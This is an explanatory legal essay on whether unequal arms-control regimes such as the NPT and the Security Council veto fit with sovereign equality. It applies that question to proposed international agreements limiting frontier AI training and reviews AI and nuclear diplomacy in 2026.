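# Sovereign equality and the legality of unequal arms-control regimes

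## What sovereign equality means in law

Sovereign equality is the principle of international law that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size, wealth or military power. It is the first principle listed in the United Nations Charter of 1945, and governments of every kind invoke it. Yet some treaties and international bodies give a few states more rights than the rest. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) prohibits nuclear weapons for all its parties except the five states that already had them. The Charter gives the same five a veto in the Security Council.

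Lawyers have argued for decades over how unequal arms-control regimes fit with sovereign equality. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because some governance proposals would keep most states from developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No such agreement exists, so lawyers can only assess the legality of proposals. The legal questions are much the same as for an arms-control treaty: whether the states consented freely, whether the rules can apply to states that stayed out, whether an emergency or a time limit changes the answer, whether anyone may use force, and whether a party can leave. These questions are hard to answer without some idea of what equality requires, and authorities differ on that more than the term "sovereign equality" suggests.

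### Treaties, custom and the states outside

International law has no legislature. Most of its precise rules come from treaties, which are written agreements between states. A treaty binds the states that join it and, as a rule, puts no duty on those that stay out, called non-parties. The other main source is custom, a practice that states generally follow and accept as law. Custom binds every state except, on the usual view, one that objected persistently while the rule was forming. A few peremptory norms, such as the prohibitions of genocide and aggression, rank above both sources, and no treaty may override them. Lawyers disagree about whether sovereign equality is one of these norms.

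The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs when treaties are binding, when they are invalid and when they end. The United States and France are not parties to it, but courts apply most of its rules to all states as customary international law.

### From San Francisco to the 1970 Declaration

The idea is much older than the Charter. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) trace it to Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel, the early modern writers on the law of nations. Vattel gave the best-known illustration in 1758, when he wrote that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic as sovereign as a great kingdom. The phrase "sovereign equality" entered diplomacy during the Second World War, when the four main Allies promised a new organisation based on the "sovereign equality of all peace-loving States". According to Koskenniemi and Kari's *Sovereign Equality* (2020), the Soviets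 added "peace-loving".

When delegates met at San Francisco in 1945 to settle the Charter, the great powers' draft already contained both the principle of sovereign equality and the permanent seats on the Security Council. Smaller states saw the tension between the two. The Dutch government had complained that January that the plan invited them to "perpetuate and legalise an existing de-facto position of inferiority". Turkey wanted the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, to have the last word on peace and security. Haiti proposed to add that members exclude racial and religious discrimination from their relations. None of these efforts changed the essentials of the plan. Koskenniemi and Kari attribute the outcome to bargaining, in which the leading powers would not join without their special status and the others reluctantly accepted this in return for a security system with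 a broad membership.

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members", although later articles give five members permanent Security Council seats and vetoes. A drafting subcommittee at San Francisco took the principle to mean that states are juridically equal, that each enjoys the rights inherent in full sovereignty, and that each must respect the personality, territory and independence of the others and carry out its own obligations faithfully. This definition does not include equal votes or a guarantee that every treaty will impose the same duties on all its parties.

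By the 1960s the newly independent states had a majority in the UN General Assembly, and many of them wanted the principle to cover more. Their opportunity came with the drafting of the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), usually known as the Friendly Relations Declaration. A special committee began work in 1964 with three rival drafts, from Czechoslovakia for the socialist states, from the United Kingdom, and from a group made up of Ghana, India, Mexico and Yugoslavia. The delegates disagreed over whether they were restating the Charter or developing it, and over whether equality had an economic side. That same year they reached consensus on a text on equality that closely followed the San Francisco list. The only substantive addition was the right of each state to choose and develop its own political, social, economic and cultural system.

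The committee could not agree on several proposals, which were therefore left out of the definition. The one that mattered most to the developing countries was a clause about control of their natural resources. Another was a right to take part equally in international institutions and multilateral treaties, which would have given a legal complaint to a state excluded from a group of states making a treaty. A third would have banned experiments with harmful effects on other countries, limiting what a government may do on its own soil because of the damage abroad.

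An Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. But the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, relied on this one in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), treating states' support for the text as evidence that they accepted its rules on the use of force as customary law.

### Equal capacity or equal results

The Austrian-born jurist Hans Kelsen gave the classic statement of the formal reading in a 1944 article written to influence the plans for the new organisation. Kelsen noted that states do not all have the same rights and duties, since a coastal state has some that an inland state lacks. He concluded that equality must mean an equal *capacity* for rights and duties, so that states in the same conditions have the same ones. He saw that this formula was nearly empty. A rule giving privileges to "any state that is a great power" would satisfy it, since any state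 that met the condition would enjoy the privilege.

For Kelsen, sovereign equality means autonomy, in the sense that in general no rule can bind a state against its will. A state may therefore agree to heavier duties than its neighbour's, or to an organisation that can outvote it, and remain its neighbour's equal in law, because it used its autonomy to accept the unequal terms. Kelsen did not think equality in this sense was enough to keep the peace. He wanted an international court with compulsory jurisdiction over every state, and warned, in a passage that Koskenniemi and Kari quote, that without one the peace would be "nothing more than a short armistice".

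On the substantive reading, equality depends on the rights, duties and influence that states actually end up with. This reading underlay the developing countries' campaign of the 1960s and 1970s. The Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui wrote in 1979 that lawyers should reformulate sovereign equality to restore to each state the basic elements of its economic independence. The substantive reading requires more than identical rules. As Koskenniemi and Kari point out, equality also means treating differently those whose situation differs in a relevant respect, which is why richer citizens pay a higher rate of tax. A lawyer who takes this reading therefore wants unequal terms where they favour the weaker side, as in trade law's preferences for developing countries and climate treaties under which more is expected of developed ones.

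Courts have mostly kept to the formal reading. In 1982 the International Court of Justice refused to count Tunisia's poverty relative to Libya in drawing their maritime boundary, because a country poor today might strike oil tomorrow. Koskenniemi and Kari offer a deeper reason for this caution. States, unlike citizens of one country, do not share enough to agree on which differences between them matter, and any official ranking of them would be uncomfortably close to the nineteenth-century "standard of civilization", by which European powers decided who counted as a full member of the system. That is a serious objection to judges sorting states by merit or need, but it has less force when governments openly negotiate differences in a treaty. The substantive reading has had most of its modest success in such treaties.

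### Simpson's three senses of equality

"Formal" and "substantive" are imprecise labels, and much confusion arises when people agree on a label but mean different things by it. In *Great powers and outlaw states*, Simpson (2004) distinguished three senses of sovereign equality: equality before courts, equality in making the law, and "existential equality", the right of a state to exist and to live under its own system.

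There is little disagreement about equality before courts. Nicaragua, a country of a few million people, sued the United States and won. Koskenniemi and Kari find no reasonable effort to undermine this part of the principle, though they mention the uneven reach of the International Criminal Court as a possible counter-example. The formal and substantive readings differ only when the judgment needs enforcing. Enforcement is up to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed a resolution in October 1986 that called on it to comply. On the formal reading, Nicaragua was treated as an equal because the judges heard it on the same terms as the United States. A substantive critic would question what the judgment was worth if the United States could block its enforcement.

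The readings diverge most on equality in law-making, which has two parts. A new rule needs a state's consent, and the state's voice should count as much as any other state's when governments write the rule and run the body that applies it. Kelsen's reading protects the requirement of consent but lets a state give up its equal voice by agreement. The veto is the obvious example, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund weight votes by financial contribution. Even defenders of legal equality have accepted such arrangements. Simpson (2012), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, notes that the Dutch jurist Pieter Kooijmans, who published a treatise on the doctrine in 1964, accepted that some inequalities must take legal form because the legal order cannot succeed without them.

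Existential equality concerns the kind of state a country may be. It is protected by the clause on choosing one's own system, which the developing and socialist states got into the consensus text of 1964. The International Court of Justice also protected it in the Nicaragua case, when it remarked that a right of "ideological intervention" would have been a "striking innovation". A state does not have to govern well to have this protection. *A political theory of state equality* defends the point philosophically, arguing that the political communities that deserve such respect need not be democratically legitimate or particularly just. Suppose a group of governments claimed a right to license frontier AI development for democracies alone. Even if each state had an equal vote in the scheme and equal access to the courts, the scheme would violate existential equality unless the excluded states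 had agreed to it.

### What a state may do when no rule forbids it

Limits on a state's armaments depend on its consent. In the Nicaragua case, the United States argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice declined to assess the claim in paragraph 269 of its 1986 judgment, because international law contains no rules limiting a sovereign state's armaments "other than such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned". The Court added that this principle is valid for all states without exception, so Nicaragua may arm as freely as the United States unless it has accepted a limit. Acceptance may come "by treaty or otherwise", which leaves room for custom and, arguably, for Security Council decisions that UN members agreed in advance to carry out.

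It is less certain that the same default covers the development of AI, because the paragraph concerns armaments and a general-purpose model is not obviously an armament. A lawyer could argue that if a state may buy tanks and missiles until it agrees otherwise, it may surely train a model whose uses are largely civilian. A state's right to develop its own economic system supports the same conclusion. But part of the worry about frontier AI is that, unlike a missile in a silo, a system could do damage in other countries without any government deciding that it should. The 1986 case did not raise that issue, and no international court appears to have ruled on AI development since.

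For a more general default, lawyers go back to the *Lotus* case of 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey could do so only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it was free to prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the present court, split six to six, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed," the court wrote. The case also concerned equality more directly, because European powers had long kept their nationals out of Ottoman courts under old treaties called capitulations, and those privileges had ended only with the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923. Koskenniemi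 and Kari call the case a vindication for Turkey, although they suspect that Turkey stayed on the periphery for a long time afterwards.

The *Lotus* principle has always had critics. Some say that a dispute about criminal jurisdiction did not require such a broad statement. Bedjaoui, by then president of the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1996, when the Court was considering nuclear weapons, that this strongly consent-based outlook had given way to one more attentive to the needs of states as a community. Judge Bruno Simma went further in the Court's 2010 proceedings on Kosovo's declaration of independence. He called the approach an "old, tired view of international law" and objected that the absence of a prohibition does not amount to a permission, because the law may be silent. Simma's point is fair for a technology this new, but it changes little in practice, because a court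 that finds the law silent still cannot declare a breach.

Existing duties of care do more to narrow the default. The Rio Declaration of 1992, like the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. Koskenniemi and Kari also see some agreement that states owe due diligence over harmful private activity, in cyberspace as well as in nature, and that this duty varies with a state's capacities. If a comparable duty applies to AI, a government that let a company train a dangerous system carelessly could be in breach even if it had signed no treaty. But a duty of care governs how a state goes about an activity, so it gives no ground for allowing the activity to the United States and forbidding it to Brazil. Most likely, then, states may develop frontier AI by default if they take due care, and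 a ban on only some states must be based on those states' consent.

### Four kinds of inequality

Legal inequality between states takes several forms, and an objection to one may not apply to another. The NPT imposes *unequal duties* because its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons applies to most parties but not to a few. *Unequal votes* can arise within a body even when all its members have the same duties, the veto being the standard example. *Unequal access* can arise without a treaty, through supplier groups, which are informal groups of exporting states that agree on what they will not sell and to whom. One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. A treaty can also have *equal text with unequal effect*. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would forbid every party to set off a nuclear explosion,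 but the United States would already have data from more than a thousand tests, while most other states would have none.

The table applies four ideas of equality to these cases, assuming the states have joined the relevant treaty. It omits equality before courts, which only the veto affects, and only during enforcement.

| Inequality | Equal capacity and consent (Kelsen) | Equal part in law-making | Right to one's own system | Equal results |
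|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal duties (NPT) | No objection | Little objection: each party chose to join | No objection: the test is a date, whatever the regime | Objection |
| Unequal votes (veto) | No objection | Objection | No objection to the vote itself | Objection |
| Unequal access (supplier group) | No objection: no general duty to sell | Objection: outsiders live with rules they did not help to write | Objection if sellers choose buyers by type of regime | Objection |
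| Equal text, unequal effect (test ban) | No objection | No objection | No objection | Objection |

The substantive reading supports an objection to all four examples, because in each the burden falls on states that start with less. It is the only reading that supports an objection to the test ban. The trade preferences reverse the direction of the burden, so that objection doesn't apply to them. Equality in law-making supports an objection to the veto and the supplier group but little or no objection to the NPT, which may surprise anyone who regards the NPT as the clearest case of discrimination in the law.

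Kelsen's reading seems to place few limits on unequal terms only because it assumes that states have consented to them. India never joined the NPT, so on his reading it would be unlawful to hold India to the treaty's terms, however sensible they are. The same would be true of a state that refused to sign an AI agreement. For states that did sign, the lawfulness of unequal terms would depend almost entirely on whether their consent was real.

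## The AI agreements to be judged

States consent to particular terms, and the proposed AI agreements differ a good deal in theirs. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that thinks building superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains a draft treaty and a commentary. The team offers the draft as an illustration for negotiators to revise and calls its numbers guesses.

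### A common ceiling with two states in charge

The purpose of the MIRI draft is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft therefore limits the total number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The same rules would apply to every party and to everyone in its jurisdiction:

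| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The party reports the run beforehand, uses only approved techniques and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions |

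The ceiling is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. They set it low on purpose because better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same amount of computation.

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit of this kind unless they know where the chips are. The draft would allow anyone to run a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters would have to be in declared sites open to inspection, and each party would have 120 days to find and register its own.

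This is a common-ceiling agreement because the limit is the same for every party. Neither an American company nor a Nigerian one could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft imposes more equal duties than the NPT does.

Only the United States and China would initially have votes on the Executive Council, which would set policy, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint the head of the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. Both countries would have to agree on any new measure, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties might join the council later, but the draft leaves that to negotiation. Until then, they could at most take part in council debates by invitation.

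The two governments would also have power over individual laboratories. A Brazilian university planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need permission from Washington and Beijing, and an American university would need Beijing's permission as well as its own government's. Scher and colleagues liken the council to the NPT's "Board of Governors", by which they must mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. But none of that board's 35 member states has a veto, so the Security Council is a closer parallel.

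The technical body could authorise runs above the ceiling for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or anything else that its director-general considered safe, unless a council member objected. An exception for an American company would therefore need China's acquiescence but no other foreign state's. If the two council members regularly allowed each other's projects and blocked those of other states, the ceiling would in practice be higher for them than for everyone else.

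Access to chips would be unequal too. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial. The council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment, even to a party, after weighing the risk that the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. The commentary presents the right to own and make chips as an incentive to join. Non-parties could still rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad, though the commentary mentions that parties could cut this off as well. Parties would also undertake to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in non-party states.

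Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. The commentary suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear regime.

Even the common ceiling would affect states differently, much as a test ban does. Models that existed before the treaty could stay in use, so a country whose companies had already trained large models would keep them, while a latecomer could not build its own.

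### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024) proposes a less drastic plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would let frontier training continue but regulate the companies that do it. Companies would notify the government before a large run, report on their security and data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Over time, regulators might also require prior approval. Belfield takes the threshold for extra scrutiny from existing rules and sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes.

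The Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield calls an NPT for AI, would give this agency leverage by barring states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulatory regimes. The ban would apply both to states that refused to regulate frontier AI and to states that tried but failed to meet the standard.

The name is a little misleading, because the NPT's group of five is permanently closed, whereas any state could qualify under Belfield's scheme by regulating its developers properly. The agreement would still have two tiers, since only qualifying states would be allowed to buy the chips and train frontier models. Much would depend on who wrote the certification standard and whether a poor state could afford to meet it.

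An import ban would also affect some states more than others. A country able to make its own advanced chips could ignore it, but few countries can make them. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This concentration would help make the ban effective, but it also means that a handful of exporting governments could operate it as a supplier group even if few importing states had agreed to it.

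Belfield separately proposes that the United States and its allies pool their frontier training in one public-private project. If they did so alongside the chip agreement, a certified state outside the alliance might be able to buy chips but have no part in the leading project. The chip agreement doesn't depend on the joint project, so the two proposals need separate legal assessments.

### Non-proliferation or monopoly

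Neither plan gives named states a permanent licence to do what all others may not. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give a reason to take the possibility of such a licence seriously. They compared ways of governing technologies with military uses and found that only one multilateral option, non-proliferation combined with norms on use ("NPT+"), has a strong historical precedent. They think NPT+ may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, although AI may have features that would make non-proliferation less effective than it has been for nuclear weapons.

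The MIRI draft is a different kind of agreement, in which restrictions backed by verification also bind the leading powers. Such restrictions would address more risks. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the difficulties of verifying them may have no technical solution, and they found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If they are right, the United States and China are more likely to accept a treaty that restricts everyone else than one that restricts them too. That likelihood has no bearing on whether such a treaty would be lawful.

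The last option Emery-Xu and colleagues describe is an "International Monopoly", which many scholars and policymakers preferred for nuclear technology in the 1940s. The American Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly on advanced AI would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to say which of the three regimes is most feasible.

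A monopoly on frontier training need not be unequal. If every state gave up such training and a common body did it for all of them, they would all have the same duties, and any dispute about equality would concern votes in that body and access to its models. If a few states controlled the body and kept the benefits, the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from a two-tier agreement.

### A hypothetical two-tier agreement

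Unequal duties are easier to test on their own in a treaty without unequal votes. The following hypothetical agreement combines the basic structure of the NPT with the MIRI draft's numbers. None of the works discussed above proposes it.

1. The United States and China, the "named states", may train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. All other parties may not, and must prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so.
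2. The list of named states is closed. No other party can qualify later, whatever its safety record or technical ability.
3. The other parties declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and admit inspectors. The named states have no such duty.
4. The named states promise the other parties access to their models for civilian use, and promise to negotiate in good faith towards a common ceiling.
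5. No party sells AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party.
6. Every party has one vote in the conference that supervises the treaty.
7. The treaty has no end date, has a withdrawal clause like the NPT's and does not authorise force.

The choice of the United States and China is an assumption, and naming five states instead would raise much the same legal problem. The closed list makes this agreement harsher than Belfield's, because an excluded state could do nothing to qualify. This agreement has unequal duties and equal votes, the reverse of the MIRI draft. Someone who objects only to unequal duties, or only to unequal votes, should therefore judge the two treaties differently.

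### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from reaching any of these agreements. The broadest recent statement is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published on 21 September 2026. It carried 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, including those of the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan.

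The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

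The published list of signatories, which remained open for further endorsements, did not include India, Japan or any of the five permanent members of the Security Council. It therefore lacked the United States and China, the two states with the most advanced AI industries. The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which would be hard to reconcile with different rules for a closed list of named states. They did not ask for such rules or for a ban on training. The Call is a political statement, and leaders who endorsed it did not consent to any legal limit on AI development.

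The United States has publicly opposed international control of AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over it. In November 2026, President Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). "SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general. His objection would cover a ceiling common to all states. It might not extend to an arrangement that restricted others and left American companies free, but he has not proposed one.

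China's public position would make a two-tier agreement awkward for a different reason. President Xi warned in July 2026 that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices", as The Daily Jagran also reported, and he offered to help developing countries build up their own AI capabilities. If the Chinese government then accepted a place on a closed list, it would have to explain that decision to those countries.

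The two governments held their first exchange on AI in the United States in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. During Xi's state visit later that month, they announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both official versions. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

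The agenda for the US-China talks is modest. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. It also notes that the United States still restricts China's access to high-end chips, although it has licensed some sales. The MIRI draft would have the two governments jointly decide who else may buy chipmaking equipment.

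*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave 27 November as the date of the next exchange. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place.

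## Consent as the basis for unequal duties in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The hypothetical two-tier agreement takes its structure from the NPT, which has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. Nearly every government has accepted the NPT's unequal terms, and on Kelsen's reading of equality, that acceptance makes them lawful. It is harder to establish exactly what the non-nuclear parties accepted and what they can do if the five nuclear-weapon states do not keep their promises.

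### How the treaty divides its parties

Article IX(3) divides the treaty's parties into two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months later, on 1 July 1968, so no government could rush a test to qualify. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China met the condition. Any other state has to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb. South Africa had built six and dismantled them before it joined in 1991. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a change to the definition, because an amendment needs the votes of all of them.

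The other articles give the two classes these duties and benefits:

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Have no duty to accept inspections | Must let the IAEA check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use |
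| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy | Have the same right |
| V | Must share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply | May receive those benefits |
| VI | Must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith | Have the same duty |

The inequality is mainly in the first two rows. Article V was meant as compensation, at a time when engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. No state carries out such explosions now, so the benefit has no practical value.

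### How the negotiators defended it

Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the idea only after China's first nuclear test in 1964 (Egeland, *The Road to Prohibition*, doctoral thesis, 2017). Formal negotiations began the next year in an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. China was not a member, and France refused to attend.

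In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, in which the non-aligned states, those outside both military alliances, set out five principles for the treaty. These included "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and that the treaty should be a step towards disarmament. The non-aligned states conceded a good deal by asking for balance rather than identical duties. Identical duties would have ruled out any treaty that let five states keep their weapons, but different duties can balance if each side gets enough in return.

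In return, most of these states wanted disarmament. Brazil asked for a binding commitment to eliminate the stockpiles, and Romania said that without strong disarmament provisions and a right to withdraw, the treaty would conflict with the equality of states. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told senators in 1966 that he was surprised the non-nuclear states were more interested in disarmament than in security guarantees. The superpowers eventually and reluctantly accepted Article VI. They also accepted an initial term of 25 years, a withdrawal clause and review conferences every five years. In Egeland's phrase, these terms let the non-nuclear states describe themselves as "equal in waiting".

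Few diplomats from the non-nuclear states expected Article VI to produce disarmament. Mohammed Shaker, who negotiated for Egypt, called it a question of principle more than of security. The historian Roland Popp goes further, regarding the "grand bargain" between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a later idealisation of a deal that the superpowers made for their own Cold War reasons. Egeland accepts much of this but replies that the superpowers deliberately worded the text so that others could read it as a bargain. The dispute matters little for the treaty's validity because a treaty, unlike a contract in English law, does not need an exchange of value. A state that accepts a bad bargain is still bound by it.

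On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and India, Brazil and France were among those that abstained. The vote showed broad political support but did not bind any state. Each state consented separately, by signing and ratifying, and several large ones, Argentina, Brazil, Algeria and Spain, refused for years before joining. Their refusals are some evidence that states had a real choice, although Egeland describes growing pressure on those that held out.

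### A right to the weapons or a fact

No article of the NPT permits the five nuclear-weapon states to possess nuclear weapons. Article IX(3) defines "nuclear-weapon State" only for the purposes of the treaty, and Article I restricts what the five may do with weapons they already have. In the Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, finds that general international law neither explicitly permits nor explicitly prohibits possessing such weapons. The five therefore rely on the default rule from the Nicaragua case that a state's arms can be limited only with its consent.

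When they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states without nuclear weapons acknowledged that others had them but did not recognise a right to have them. If they had recognised such a right, they would have had trouble demanding its abolition later. As it is, they can press for disarmament and join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, as many have, without going back on anything they signed.

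India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they are as free to possess nuclear weapons as the five nuclear-weapon states. India's tests in 1974 and 1998, and Pakistan's in 1998, did not breach the treaty. *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, states that the regime does not apply to non-parties. In Boothby's view, customary law does not ban possession either, because too many militarily significant states have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's for such a ban to form. Even a narrower customary rule, forbidding the weapons only to states that acquired them after the five, would probably not bind India, which has objected to that distinction since the 1960s.

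### A duty to negotiate or to disarm

Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to achieve nuclear disarmament. The same duty applies to negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Taken literally, "pursue" means that a state can negotiate seriously, fail to reach agreement and still have fulfilled its duty.

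The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of them could ever be lawful. The judges added unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, which makes disarmament itself part of the duty.

The addition has had critics ever since. As *The Meaning of Article VI* notes, Christopher Ford argued in 2007 that the Court had exceeded its powers, since nobody had asked it about Article VI. *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* considers it difficult, if not impossible, to prove a legal obligation to enter into a comprehensive disarmament agreement. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's president in 1996, thought the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and achieve it had probably become customary law, owed to all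 states. If he was right, India and Pakistan have a duty to work for disarmament even though they had no duty to refrain from building the bomb. The Court did not settle the point, and its advisory opinions do not bind states.

In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, Hood (2026) argues that the two readings of Article VI have much the same result, because states that negotiate meaningfully and keep compromising will eventually disarm. This seems too hopeful. An arbitral tribunal held in 1972 that good faith requires serious efforts towards an agreement but does not require the parties to reach one, and states negotiating honestly can still fail to agree on inspections or a third state's weapons. Under either reading, a government that never tries is in breach. The *Lake Lanoux* tribunal in 1957 listed breaking off talks without justification and abnormal delay as signs of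 bad faith. A claimant would therefore do better to prove a refusal to negotiate than to argue that disarmament is overdue, since Article VI sets no date for it.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, tried to bring such a claim in April 2014 by filing applications against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the other six did not consent to be sued. The claim against the United Kingdom relied on Article VI and custom, while those against India and Pakistan could rely only on custom.

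In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the respondents could not have known that it opposed their conduct specifically. At a conference two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had accused the nuclear-armed states in general of failing to meet their obligations, but had not said what the United Kingdom in particular was doing wrong. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The votes in the other two were nine to seven.

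A diplomatic note sent before filing might have cured that defect. But in February 2017 the British government changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude nuclear disarmament disputes unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also took part. So no international court has ruled on whether a nuclear-weapon state has broken Article VI, and none is likely to soon.

### The 2026 Review Conference

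Because the treaty has no court, the parties argue about compliance at review conferences held every five years. Hood explains that if all parties agree on a final document that interprets the treaty, their agreement counts when lawyers later interpret it. The final document agreed in 2000 includes an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals.

The conference that met in New York in April and May 2026 added nothing to this. Many non-nuclear-weapon states wanted specific disarmament steps with dates, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. But the final draft weakened much of the language on the nuclear states' obligations, the news agency IPS (2026) reported. For example, Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators removed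 a direct call on the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026), he told reporters that several sections had caused difficulty, but that a very important reason was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on that sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

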